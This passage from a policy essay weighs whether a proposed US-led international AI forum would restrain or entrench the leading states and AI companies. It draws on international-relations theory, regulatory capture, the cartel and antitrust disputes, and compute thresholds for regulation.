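Stephen Krasner also thinks power decides the outcome, but he starts from cases in which every state would gain from an agreement. His *Global Communications and National Power* argues that states negotiating over communications mostly fought about which agreement to choose. He describes them as choosing between points on the "Pareto frontier", the set of agreements under which no party can do better without another doing worse. A common AI test based on CAISI's methods and one based on methods that a poorer country can afford might both be better than no common test. Each side would still prefer its own, and the side that could more easily do without an agreement would probably get its way.

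Krasner found that states created no common rules for radio broadcasting or for remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles. They did create rules for allocating radio frequencies and for telecommunications, where no state could solve the problem alone. A country with satellites can photograph another without its consent, but two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other however powerful their owners are. The rules also changed as power shifted between states.

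This distinction fits two decisions the United States made in the autumn of 2026, when it refused France's testing group but agreed to an incident channel with Beijing. It can test American models without foreign help, but it has a much harder time learning about an accident in a Chinese data centre unless China reports it. Two decisions are too few to confirm a theory, but they suggest that a forum has better prospects where the leader needs something from the other members.

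### Joining a forum and losing by it

In Krasner's cases, every party gains something from an agreement. Lloyd Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* that some states join agreements that make them worse off, which he attributes to other states' "go-it-alone power". States that would benefit from an arrangement even without the others can set it up by themselves. The others can then no longer keep things as they were and have to choose between joining and being left out, and they may dislike both.

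Gruber (1999), in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, applies the argument to NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. He says the Canadian and Mexican governments intensely disliked the agreement but joined without being coerced, because they did not want to be left behind. It is hard to establish what a government would have preferred in a situation that no longer existed, and Mexico's government had asked for trade talks in 1990.

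The hypothetical country deciding whether to join an AI forum shows how this could happen. Frontier models were worth 100 a year to it, the best substitute was worth 70, and the forum's rules cost it 15. We assume for now that a member never loses access.

| Situation | Yearly value to the country |
|---|---|
| No forum; the country buys frontier models on the open market | 100 |
| The country joins the forum | 100 − 15 = 85 |
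| The country stays out and uses the substitute | 70 |

The country joins because 85 is better than the 70 it would have if it stayed out, but it is still 15 worse off than before the forum existed. Someone who knew only that it joined voluntarily might conclude that the forum had benefited it.

The order of June 2026 complicates the comparison, because access was not secure without a forum either. Let *q* be the risk of a cut-off without a forum and *p* the risk for a member. The country is better off than before if

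85 − 30*p* > 100 − 30*q*, which means *q* − *p* > 0.5.

The forum would thus have to lower the risk by more than 50 percentage points, which is a lot to expect given that the actual interruption lasted less than three weeks. Safer AI could also make up for the loss if it were worth more than 15 a year to the country, but the country would get most of that benefit without joining.

Go-it-alone power is probably weaker in AI than in trade, because American developers lose sales when they turn customers away, and those customers can use Chinese models instead. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance credits Gruber with a new insight into why states join international institutions, but disagrees with his explanation of why these institutions have multiplied and grown stronger.

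A forum could harm some countries even if its rules are loose. Gruber (2005), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, examines the European Monetary System, which let its members periodically adjust their exchange rates. He suggests that powerful founders allow this kind of flexibility so that the states that lose from an arrangement can soften it and are less likely to try to overthrow it. OpenAI's September plan lets each government decide whether to adopt the standards. This would make the plan easier to tolerate, but a country could still be worse off than if nobody had proposed it.

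### A leader that limits itself

John Ikenberry's theory is the most hopeful one for Altman. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) describes three choices for a state that has gained power by winning a major war. It can dominate the other states, abandon them, or use its temporary advantage to build a lasting order. The weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. To win their consent to such an order, the leader limits its own freedom to use its power, and in return they accept rules that favour it and may last beyond the peak of its power.

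In Ikenberry's theory, two main conditions favor the bargain. The first is a large gap in power, because the leader then has more to offer and the others have more to fear. The second is democracy, because institutions that link democracies are harder to undo, which makes their promises of restraint more credible. His main example is the period from 1944 to 1951, when the United States led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods institutions, which include the International Monetary Fund. He acknowledges that the United States tried to bind the others while keeping itself as free as possible. *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (Ikenberry, 1998) uses the same bargain to explain why America's alliances outlasted the Soviet threat.

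If Ikenberry is right, a forum could both restrain the United States and strengthen it, because the country would accept limits in exchange for a longer lead. Washington must benefit if it is to take part, so a government thinking of joining should worry less about that than about whether the limits are real.

Ikenberry's conditions hold only partly for AI. No war has destroyed the old order, and the American lead is large in computing power but modest in models. Trump also expects the United States to stay ahead, and a leader that expects this has little reason to make concessions now to win other countries' consent. Countries that expect the lead to shrink have a reason to wait for better terms, a difficulty Ikenberry raises himself. The June order, which a cabinet secretary issued in a private letter, also weakens the argument that a democracy's promises are hard to undo. A treaty or a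 statute would reassure allies more than a statement by the president or by OpenAI.

### The case that a US-led forum entrenches

Görgen reads the plans of Amodei, Hassabis and Altman as parts of a single regime. Amodei's plan supplies the hard domestic rules, Hassabis's a testing body, and Altman's the "outer facade", an international forum that makes access depend on accepting American standards. Görgen objects that this regime has no treaty, charter or vote, and that the companies it would regulate designed it.

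Görgen contrasts the plans with *We Must Act Now*, a four-sentence statement of 13 July organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. They asked governments and industry to build institutions that would steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them, but did not say who should control or pay for these institutions. Görgen thinks the company heads filled that gap with bodies of their own design. He adds that the signatories came mostly from American and European institutions and wrote of "our economy" in the singular, as if AI would affect every country alike.

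Görgen makes the three plans look more coordinated than they are. Amodei wants the government to have the power from the start to block a release, while OpenAI's September plan rules out approval requirements. Görgen also treats China generously, describing its new organisation as multilateral without asking what it would require of Chinese developers. But his main point does not depend on coordination. If each company head independently proposes to begin with American rules, other countries still join after Americans have written them.

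Altman's wording moved in this direction. At the G7 summit, according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*, he called for a forum "for discussion" that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and serve as "a venue for cooperation among nations". Two weeks later, in the *Financial Times*, he described the forum as "US-led" and the standards as "accepted", no longer "globally accepted", and he promised technology to those who follow the rules instead of a venue for cooperation. The plan may have changed less than the wording, because Semafor reported that the executives and leaders in Evian had already discussed a forum that the United States might lead.

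At the same summit, Altman told the leaders that OpenAI, as "an American company", would be governed by US law but recognised "the sovereignty of the democratic nations in this room", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). This recognition would not help those nations much if US law required OpenAI to cut off their access.

Other critics outside the two leading states share Görgen's concern. In June, Celso Amorim, the chief foreign policy adviser to Brazil's president, described AI as a contest between two powers over rare earths, data and the rules for the technology, with Latin America and Europe on the sidelines (South China Morning Post, *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race*, 2026). *Governing AI*, an opinion article in Pakistan's The News, argues that the countries with the least influence over the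 rules bear the greatest burdens. It cites Stanford's finding that a few advanced economies have produced 75 per cent of the world's AI legislation, though that figure does not show which of those laws affect other countries. It also says that the Global South takes no part in the conversation. Kenya, however, belongs to the network of safety institutes, as its only African member.

*The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) adds that a country that joins a forum also helps the forum's leader by making the leader's rules look legitimate. Schoemaker, who works at the Geneva Graduate Institute, describes a fortnight in July when the UN, Hassabis and China each presented a way to govern AI, while the American alliance Pax Silica was already tying access to chips to political alignment. He thinks being offered these options leads small states to believe that all they can do is choose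 a patron. Whether they need one depends partly on the technology. If cheap open models remain good enough, small states would have time to build something with their neighbours.

His example is Africa. In November 2025 the Smart Africa alliance set up an Africa AI Council to pool its members' resources, after the announcement of a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. Spent entirely on H100 chips at $25,000 each, that sum would buy 2.4 million of them, more computing power than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. In practice the fund could buy fewer, because data centres also need buildings and electricity, and Schoemaker says donors have announced far more money than the fund has paid out. Most of the chips would also have to come from American companies, under American export rules. More than fifty African governments could still get better terms by pooling their resources than by negotiating separately.

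### The case that it restrains

Görgen's own facts support part of the opposite case. If a few companies in two countries build nearly all frontier AI, a rule for frontier developers will apply mainly to those companies. A ban on releasing any model that fails a test for help with biological weapons would change little in Brazil, but it could prevent an American company from launching a product. This argument applies only to rules about conduct, and OpenAI's September plan mostly concerns measurement and reporting.

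Members would also gain information and a regular place to raise objections. An official who receives test results and incident reports can ask better questions of both the developer and the American government. Objecting may have little effect in a single dispute, but repeated objections in a standing body create a record, and a government that ignores them has to explain itself to the same partners at the next meeting. The leading state can limit this benefit by sharing only what it chooses.

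For many governments, the most persuasive argument for a forum is that without one, Washington would decide alone. Görgen describes what Washington has already done on its own. The Treasury runs Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software vulnerabilities, with the Defense Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and uses frontier models including Mythos to protect critical infrastructure. The government has also arranged to review new models before their release. Congress did not vote on any of these measures. Görgen uses these facts to argue against American plans, but they also explain why a foreign government might want to join a forum even if it had little influence there.

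Gruber's theory is a reason not to accept that comparison too quickly. Almost any forum looks attractive compared with a sudden cut-off, and the United States controls how likely a cut-off is. If a forum left US export powers unchanged, the United States would discuss its decisions with others but still make them alone. The forum might even make the next order easier to defend, because Washington could say it had consulted its partners.

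The specialists at the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise agreed that any multilateral forum would be more likely to make progress if the United States took part. Other countries therefore have a reason to bargain over the terms of a US-led forum before they reject it.

### Four questions to ask of a forum

Four questions help to separate a forum that limits its leader from one that mainly limits everyone else.

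1. *Does the rule bind the leader first?* If others must open their laboratories first, the leader can learn what it wants and then withdraw, as the Baruch Plan would have allowed.
2. *Can the leader block a finding against itself?* A rule means little if the country that broke it can stop the forum from saying so.
3. *Can the leader withhold the benefits alone?* A member that can lose access without a decision by the forum depends on the leader's goodwill, whatever the forum's rules are.
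4. *Can others act if the leader breaks the rule?* They might be able to suspend its vote, stop sharing information with it or keep its products out of their markets.

The nuclear regime does badly on the first question because it exempts five states from mandatory inspection. Aviation does better on the fourth because foreign regulators can ground American aircraft. In the table, the leader is the United States in the first three rows, China in the fourth, and both countries in the last.

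| Proposal | Does the rule bind the leader first? | Can the leader block a finding against itself? | Can it withhold benefits alone? | Can others act if it breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum | Only if Congress adopts the standards first | Not specified | Yes; nothing in the plan limits US export controls | Not specified |
| Hassabis's body | Yes, for developers, once the tests become compulsory | Not specified, but the body would be American | Yes, for entry to the US market | Not specified |
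| French G7 plan | Partly; most of the models to test would be American, but whether a company could refuse is not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| WAICO | No duty announced for Chinese developers | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| US-China dialogue | No rule yet | Yes, since no third party makes findings | Yes; either can stop sharing information | Only the other party; no procedure announced |

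Some of these gaps may be smaller than they look. The treaty that WAICO's founders have signed may cover points missing from China's announcements. Most public information about the French plan comes from the French minister and an anonymous American official, who may have left out details.

Even so, none of the five clearly gives other countries a way to act against the leader. Hassabis's proposal does best on the first question, because its compulsory tests would reach American companies before any foreign government had to act. But other countries would have no part in the body he proposes at first, so the American government would be restraining American companies. This would help safety but leave the American government as free as before.

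A forum that did well on all four questions might never open, because the leader would refuse to join. Ikenberry's bargain suggests looking for limits that burden the leader less than the other members' consent benefits it. Such limits might include a duty to notify members and hear from them before a cut-off, and an independent staff that publishes test results while Washington keeps its veto over new limits on training. Doing well on the fourth question depends least on the leader's consent, because countries that buy AI could agree on import bans among themselves.

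The questions concern power, and a forum could restrain the leading states while its rules did nothing for safety. A forum that the United States dominated could still prevent a serious accident by making American developers test more carefully.

### A forum of the two leading states

An agreement between the United States and China could be the clearest case of improving safety without being fair, because it would cover most frontier development but give no other country a vote. It could amount to shared dominance by the two countries, depending on whom it restricted.

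Suppose the two agreed not to train any model above a certain amount of computing power. If the limit applied only to them, it would reduce their dominance, since a French or Emirati company could in time overtake them. They would therefore soon want the limit to cover everyone. They could enforce it by refusing chips and other supplies to countries that did not accept it, using what Gruber calls go-it-alone power, here held jointly by two states. A universal limit would be fairer than the nuclear treaty's exemption for five states. But the two would keep their existing models and data centres, and would be the first to pull ahead again if the agreement collapsed.

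Such an agreement could still lower the risks for everyone. If each government trusted the other to hold back, neither would have to let its developers skip tests to keep up. A Kenyan bank would benefit from fewer break-ins by AI agents even though Kenya had no say in the rules. American and Soviet limits on nuclear weapons also made other countries safer without including them in the negotiations. The benefit would last only as long as both governments wanted it to. They would also have less reason to deal with problems that mainly hurt other countries, such as the loss of service jobs that worries Görgen.

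The specialists at the July meeting expected little from the UN General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular issues, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models and reporting risks that could spread through the financial system. Both issues matter to other countries, whose companies use these models and whose banks deal with American and Chinese banks. Several participants also feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would strengthen the tendency to see AI governance as divided into two camps.

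Third countries could support a two-state agreement and, in return, ask the two governments to publish the rule, admit new members on the same terms as the founders, and warn any country affected by an incident. The last request would be the easiest to grant, because a warning might embarrass the government that sent it but would not reduce its lead.

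## Would a forum restrain the leading firms or strengthen them?

A forum that limited what the US government could do might still benefit the companies whose models it was supposed to govern. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules meant to protect the public come to serve the regulated industry, or the largest companies in it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Capture can happen without bribery, because a regulator that gets its information, staff and money from a few companies may come to see problems as they do.

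Leading firms could influence an AI forum in all these ways. OpenAI has already drafted much of the agenda, and its September plan gives national industry bodies a part in setting the standards. Few people outside the leading laboratories know how frontier training works, so a forum would have to borrow or hire experts from those laboratories, who may hope to return. Hassabis expects industry to pay most of his standards body's costs.

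The rules could also favour large companies because compliance would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, while a company with $200 million would spend 10 per cent. A large company can therefore gain from a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its rivals proportionally more.

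Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies this idea to Amodei's embedded evaluators, which Anthropic accepted voluntarily and wants governments to require of its competitors. The article borrows Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers supported them for profit, and the article argues that Amodei is both. It also cites the $5.3 billion spent on federal lobbying in the United States in 2025 as evidence that companies want rules. That figure shows little about AI, because it covers every industry and companies also lobby to prevent rules. A mixed motive also does not make a rule wrong, because a supporter's profit has no bearing on whether the moral argument for the rule is right.

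### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the best-known accusation on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he called the largest American laboratories "a cartel by any other name". A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition among themselves, for example by restricting output. Gomez accepts that AI's risks are real and that it needs guardrails, but he objects to a handful of dominant companies setting the world's safety standards while also deciding how fast the technology advances.

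Gomez offers two precedents. The first dates from 1975, when the SEC, the American financial regulator, gave three credit-rating agencies an official status without publishing how others could earn it. The agencies were paid by the companies whose bonds they graded. Gomez says there were still only three agencies 25 years later, and that they then gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. He leaves out that the SEC had recognised several others in the meantime, which disappeared through mergers. Still, the barrier to new agencies was real, and Congress replaced the SEC's informal process with a registration system in 2006.

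The rating agencies resemble AI evaluators more than AI developers. Being paid by the companies they graded probably harmed their judgement more than being few in number did. Accenture is in a similar position, because Anthropic pays it to evaluate Anthropic. The precedent is therefore a good argument for having someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluator.

Gomez's second precedent is closer to the dispute over slowing down. In 1985 European carmakers obtained an exemption from competition law, arguing that they should control who sold and serviced their cars because cars were complex and safety-critical. In 2002 the European Commission replaced the exemption with rules that gave dealers and independent repairers more freedom.

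Gomez also has a commercial interest, because Cohere can sell more when customers trust American laboratories less. Cohere sells models that customers run on their own computers, and after the US order of June 2026 it received a "huge number of inbounds" from companies and governments, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). In September it agreed to merge with the German company Aleph Alpha in a deal valuing the two at about $20 billion.

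People who are not in Gomez's business have made similar complaints. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, said the AI giants wanted "cartel-like policy" (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026). Gomez does want a globally coordinated response, with solutions from the public and government in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026). A forum run by governments could fit that description, but the Standards Authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hope to open by early 2027 could not.

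In August, Amodei had answered much the same charge from David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. In a post on X, Amodei replied that fair institutions can spread power instead of concentrating it, just as courts protect weak people better than mob justice does. He wrote that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that pacing would restrain the best models while letting the others catch up. If that is true, the proposals do not raise rivals' costs, but Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules still stands.

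### Do the thresholds spare smaller companies?

Amodei's defence depends on where each rule starts to apply. For thresholds based on computing power, the cost of renting the chips gives a rough idea of who could reach them. At the speed an H100 typically achieves in training, and an assumed price of $2 an hour,

cost = operations ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Cost of renting the chips |
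|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | The example given by Trager and colleagues | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁵ operations | The European Union's AI Act, for models presumed to carry systemic risk | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ operations | California's SB 53 and Belfield's proposal | $140 million |

The cost covers only the final training run, not staff or failed experiments. Even so, a rule that starts at 10²⁴ operations would apply to many start-ups, while one that starts at 10²⁶ currently exempts most of them. If the threshold stays fixed, it will exempt fewer start-ups as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $17 million after six years.

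SB 53 adds a revenue test. A company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations has some duties whatever its revenue, but the heavier ones begin at $500 million. Amodei therefore slightly overstates the exemption when he says the law completely exempts companies below that threshold. The legal site Lawfare notes that start-ups also dispute that such laws protect them. Cohere, which reported annual recurring revenue of about $240 million for 2025, would face the same duties as companies many times its size if its revenue slightly more than doubled.

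Hassabis would use benchmark scores, which makes it harder to choose between a fixed threshold and one that rises with the frontier. If the qualifying score stayed fixed, Chinese models would reach it about seven months after American ones on average, and smaller developers would reach it some time later. If it rose with the frontier, smaller developers would remain exempt, but so would a model as dangerous as one that had needed testing a year earlier. A forum concerned with biological weapons has to keep a fixed threshold for that danger, regardless of the effect on competition. A moving threshold makes more sense for limits on the pace of development.

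Amodei's proposed November law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. For an initial 60 to 90 days, it would bar a developer from using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. A qualified agency such as CAISSI would set the capability thresholds, but the essay gives no values, so it is not yet clear whether the law would cover Cohere.

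### How AI companies influence policy

Gomez and Sacks fear rules that are too heavy for newcomers, whereas specialists in AI policy have mostly worried that rules will be too weak. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 of these specialists about regulatory capture in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The specialists were mainly concerned that companies' influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

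| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information others receive | 9 |
| The companies' prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These are counts of opinions from a small sample, so they show which channels specialists notice but don't measure how much each one changes policy. Nevertheless, the company heads did set the agenda at Evian.

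A draft federal law that Anthropic circulated in Congress shows how influence can produce a weak rule. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked version. To stop a model's training, the Commerce Secretary would have to prove to a particular court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Any order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. States could no longer require companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluation.

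Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that policymakers had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that it had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. He said Anthropic would revise the limits on state laws (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). It is normal for a company to draft a bill at officials' request, but this one would have given the government less power to restrain AI companies than Amodei had called for in June, and the public learned of it only through a leak. By the end of November, Diario TI reports, Amodei wanted regulators who could block releases, training and internal use, and federal rules that states could exceed. Public criticism may have helped bring about this change, and a forum that negotiated its standards in private would face less of it.

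The White House does not plan to publish the Trump administration's voluntary framework for reviewing new models, which can give officials access for up to 30 days, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. OpenAI knows what officials asked for because it went through the process with its Astra model, but a smaller developer that expects to need a review next year does not have that information.

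### Whether industry bodies discipline their members

The American chemical industry provides some of the best evidence on self-regulation. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry started Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes of safe practice. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared members' plants with similar non-member plants between 1988 and 2001, and adjusted for the fact that companies chose whether to join. Weighted by toxicity, members' plants released 15.9 per cent more pollution than the others. The programme had no outside certification in those years and did little to punish members who broke their promises.

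FINRA's powers over its members should give it a better record than that, but large firms may still get gentler treatment. *The SEC and the Financial Industry* (Gadinis, 2012) examines cases that FINRA's overseer, the SEC, brought against brokers before the financial crisis. The SEC more often penalised only the company, and no individuals, when the defendant was a big firm. Employees of big firms were also less likely than those of small ones to be banned from the industry for comparable violations. This evidence is indirect, since the SEC is a government agency. But an industry body that depended on its largest members for money would have even more reason to go easy on them.

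In a body with only three founders, two might punish the third to hold back a competitor, or all three might be lenient because each expected to need leniency later. Giving independent members a majority of votes on disciplinary panels could prevent both.

### The two Brookings conditions

The Brookings analysts in effect set two conditions on the companies' offer, wider participation and enforceable results. Governments would oversee the whole process. The analysts wrote that without enforcement, a standard is "only a suggestion". They also wanted the standards to go beyond safety tests. For instance, companies that control models and computing power could be required to let other developers connect their applications, give them access to the computing power they need, and submit to audits of their conduct.

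These additions would help a company like Cohere more than any exemption from testing, because they would limit how the leading firms use their market position. They would also make the negotiations longer and harder. The condition on participation is easy to meet formally, but a charity with two AI specialists cannot examine every draft that OpenAI's staff submit. A forum could use part of a levy on developers to pay independent experts to do so.

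Enforcement without wider participation could make capture worse, because competitors would then have to follow rules the companies had written. Enforcement and wider participation therefore need to be introduced together. Brookings does not say which body would impose penalties or how an American company could be made to comply if the US government objected.

The Brookings article discloses that Google and Meta are general, unrestricted donors to the institution, and says the donations did not influence its conclusions. Direct influence is less likely because some of the article's advice goes against the donors' interests, notably the audits and the duty to open their infrastructure to others. But both companies would also benefit from one set of international rules instead of many, which is the part of the offer that Brookings accepted.

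### When competitors agree to slow down

American antitrust law lets a company slow its own development for any reason, but it restricts agreements between competitors to do so. On 18 September, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would give customers less improvement for the same price, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*. The newspaper compares such a slowdown to four carmakers agreeing not to build a faster car for several years.

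The plaintiffs must first prove that an agreement exists. They point to the executives' public support for Amodei's essay and to a July statement by senior laboratory employees about the pressure not to slow down alone. Four executives can publicly support the same idea without agreeing to carry it out. But Vernier (2026) reports in *Ralentir l'IA par sécurité, ou s'entendre entre concurrents?* that Altman also said OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before going ahead. No court had ruled on the claims at that point.

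Safety is not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled on a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies could argue that shared tests make their products better, which courts can weigh in their favour. A private agreement to improve capabilities more slowly would be much harder to defend.

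A common AI safety standard could also become the most that any developer does. The US Justice Department raised a similar concern in 1969, when it accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the controls' introduction. The programme had a worthy purpose, but the department said it removed the pressure on each company to be first. The companies settled the case without a trial.

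Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. By October the companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies were trying to protect their businesses from competitors.

AI companies may not need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a competition lawyer, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can, for example, describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. However, a favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and an American exemption would not apply abroad. Vernier points out that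 Canada makes some agreements between competitors to restrict supply a crime, with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

Governments can avoid most of this difficulty by making the rule themselves, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observes that much of what Amodei wanted had already become law in Europe in August 2025. The members of an intergovernmental forum could agree on a limit and each put it into law. American law generally allows companies to lobby together for such a limit, so the forum would still need its own experts to judge whether the proposed limit served the public.

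### The reported stake in OpenAI

*Sam Altman Pushes for US-Led Global AI Watchdog*, an article on a German technology site, says reports suggest OpenAI also floated the idea of giving the Trump administration a 5 per cent stake in the company. The article does not identify the reports or say who made the proposal or on what terms, so the proposal remains unconfirmed.

Such a stake would give the government, which employs the regulator, a reason to avoid strict decisions. For every $100 billion that OpenAI was worth, the government's 5 per cent would be worth $5 billion, and it would lose $500 million of that if a ban on one model cut the company's value by a tenth. That loss would be fifty times CAISI's annual budget. Officials might still make the right decision, but Anthropic and Google would wonder whether OpenAI's tests were as hard as theirs, and foreign governments would see the leader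 of the forum profiting from one of the companies it governed.

Governments sometimes own shares in companies. In 2025 the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, arranged for the United States to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. A stake in an AI company could give the public a share of the profits, and voting shares might give officials some control. To protect the regulator's independence, Congress could put the shares in a separate fund whose managers had no contact with the testers. If the government held equal stakes in all the leading American laboratories, it would have no financial reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but it would gain one to favour American companies over foreign ones such as Cohere or Mistral.

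### Open-weight developers and companies from smaller countries

A rule can exclude open-weight developers without mentioning size. The companies that signed the Paris Call accepted that developers should be able to interrupt their systems. An open-weight developer cannot do this once others have copies, so if a forum made this ability a condition of release, developers could no longer publish the weights of any model the rule covered. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models and to test them as they approach the frontier. That would be a fairer rule, provided the testers measured how dangerous a model was and did not assume that openness made it dangerous.

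Most large AI companies favour open weights in principle. In July, Cohere and some of the biggest AI companies signed a letter that Jensen Huang of Nvidia organised in support of open weights, but Anthropic did not (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). The French company Mistral, which publishes many of its models, accuses some incumbents of seeking regulation "designed to favour them over competitors" (quoted in The Indian Express).

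A slowdown limited to the frontier would help companies behind it catch up. Anthropic says it has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. If the other leaders did the same and a developer seven months behind kept its schedule, the gap would shrink by about a fifth. Such a loss is some evidence for Amodei's claim that pacing hurts the leaders, although Anthropic describes its delay as an experiment and can end it.

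Smaller companies could also save money if countries accepted each other's tests, as they accept each other's aircraft certificates. If each country's test cost $2 million, a company selling in five countries would pay $2 million instead of $10 million. OpenAI would save the same amount, but it would be a tiny share of its spending. The benefit to smaller companies would depend on whether the test suited firms with fewer staff and chips, so these firms would need seats on the committee that designed it.

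Canadian companies would not all want the same things from a forum. A software company that builds on American models would gain from a guarantee that Washington could not suddenly cut it off. The same guarantee would take away one of the best selling points of Cohere, a Canadian company that develops its own models, because customers would have less reason to seek an alternative to American suppliers.
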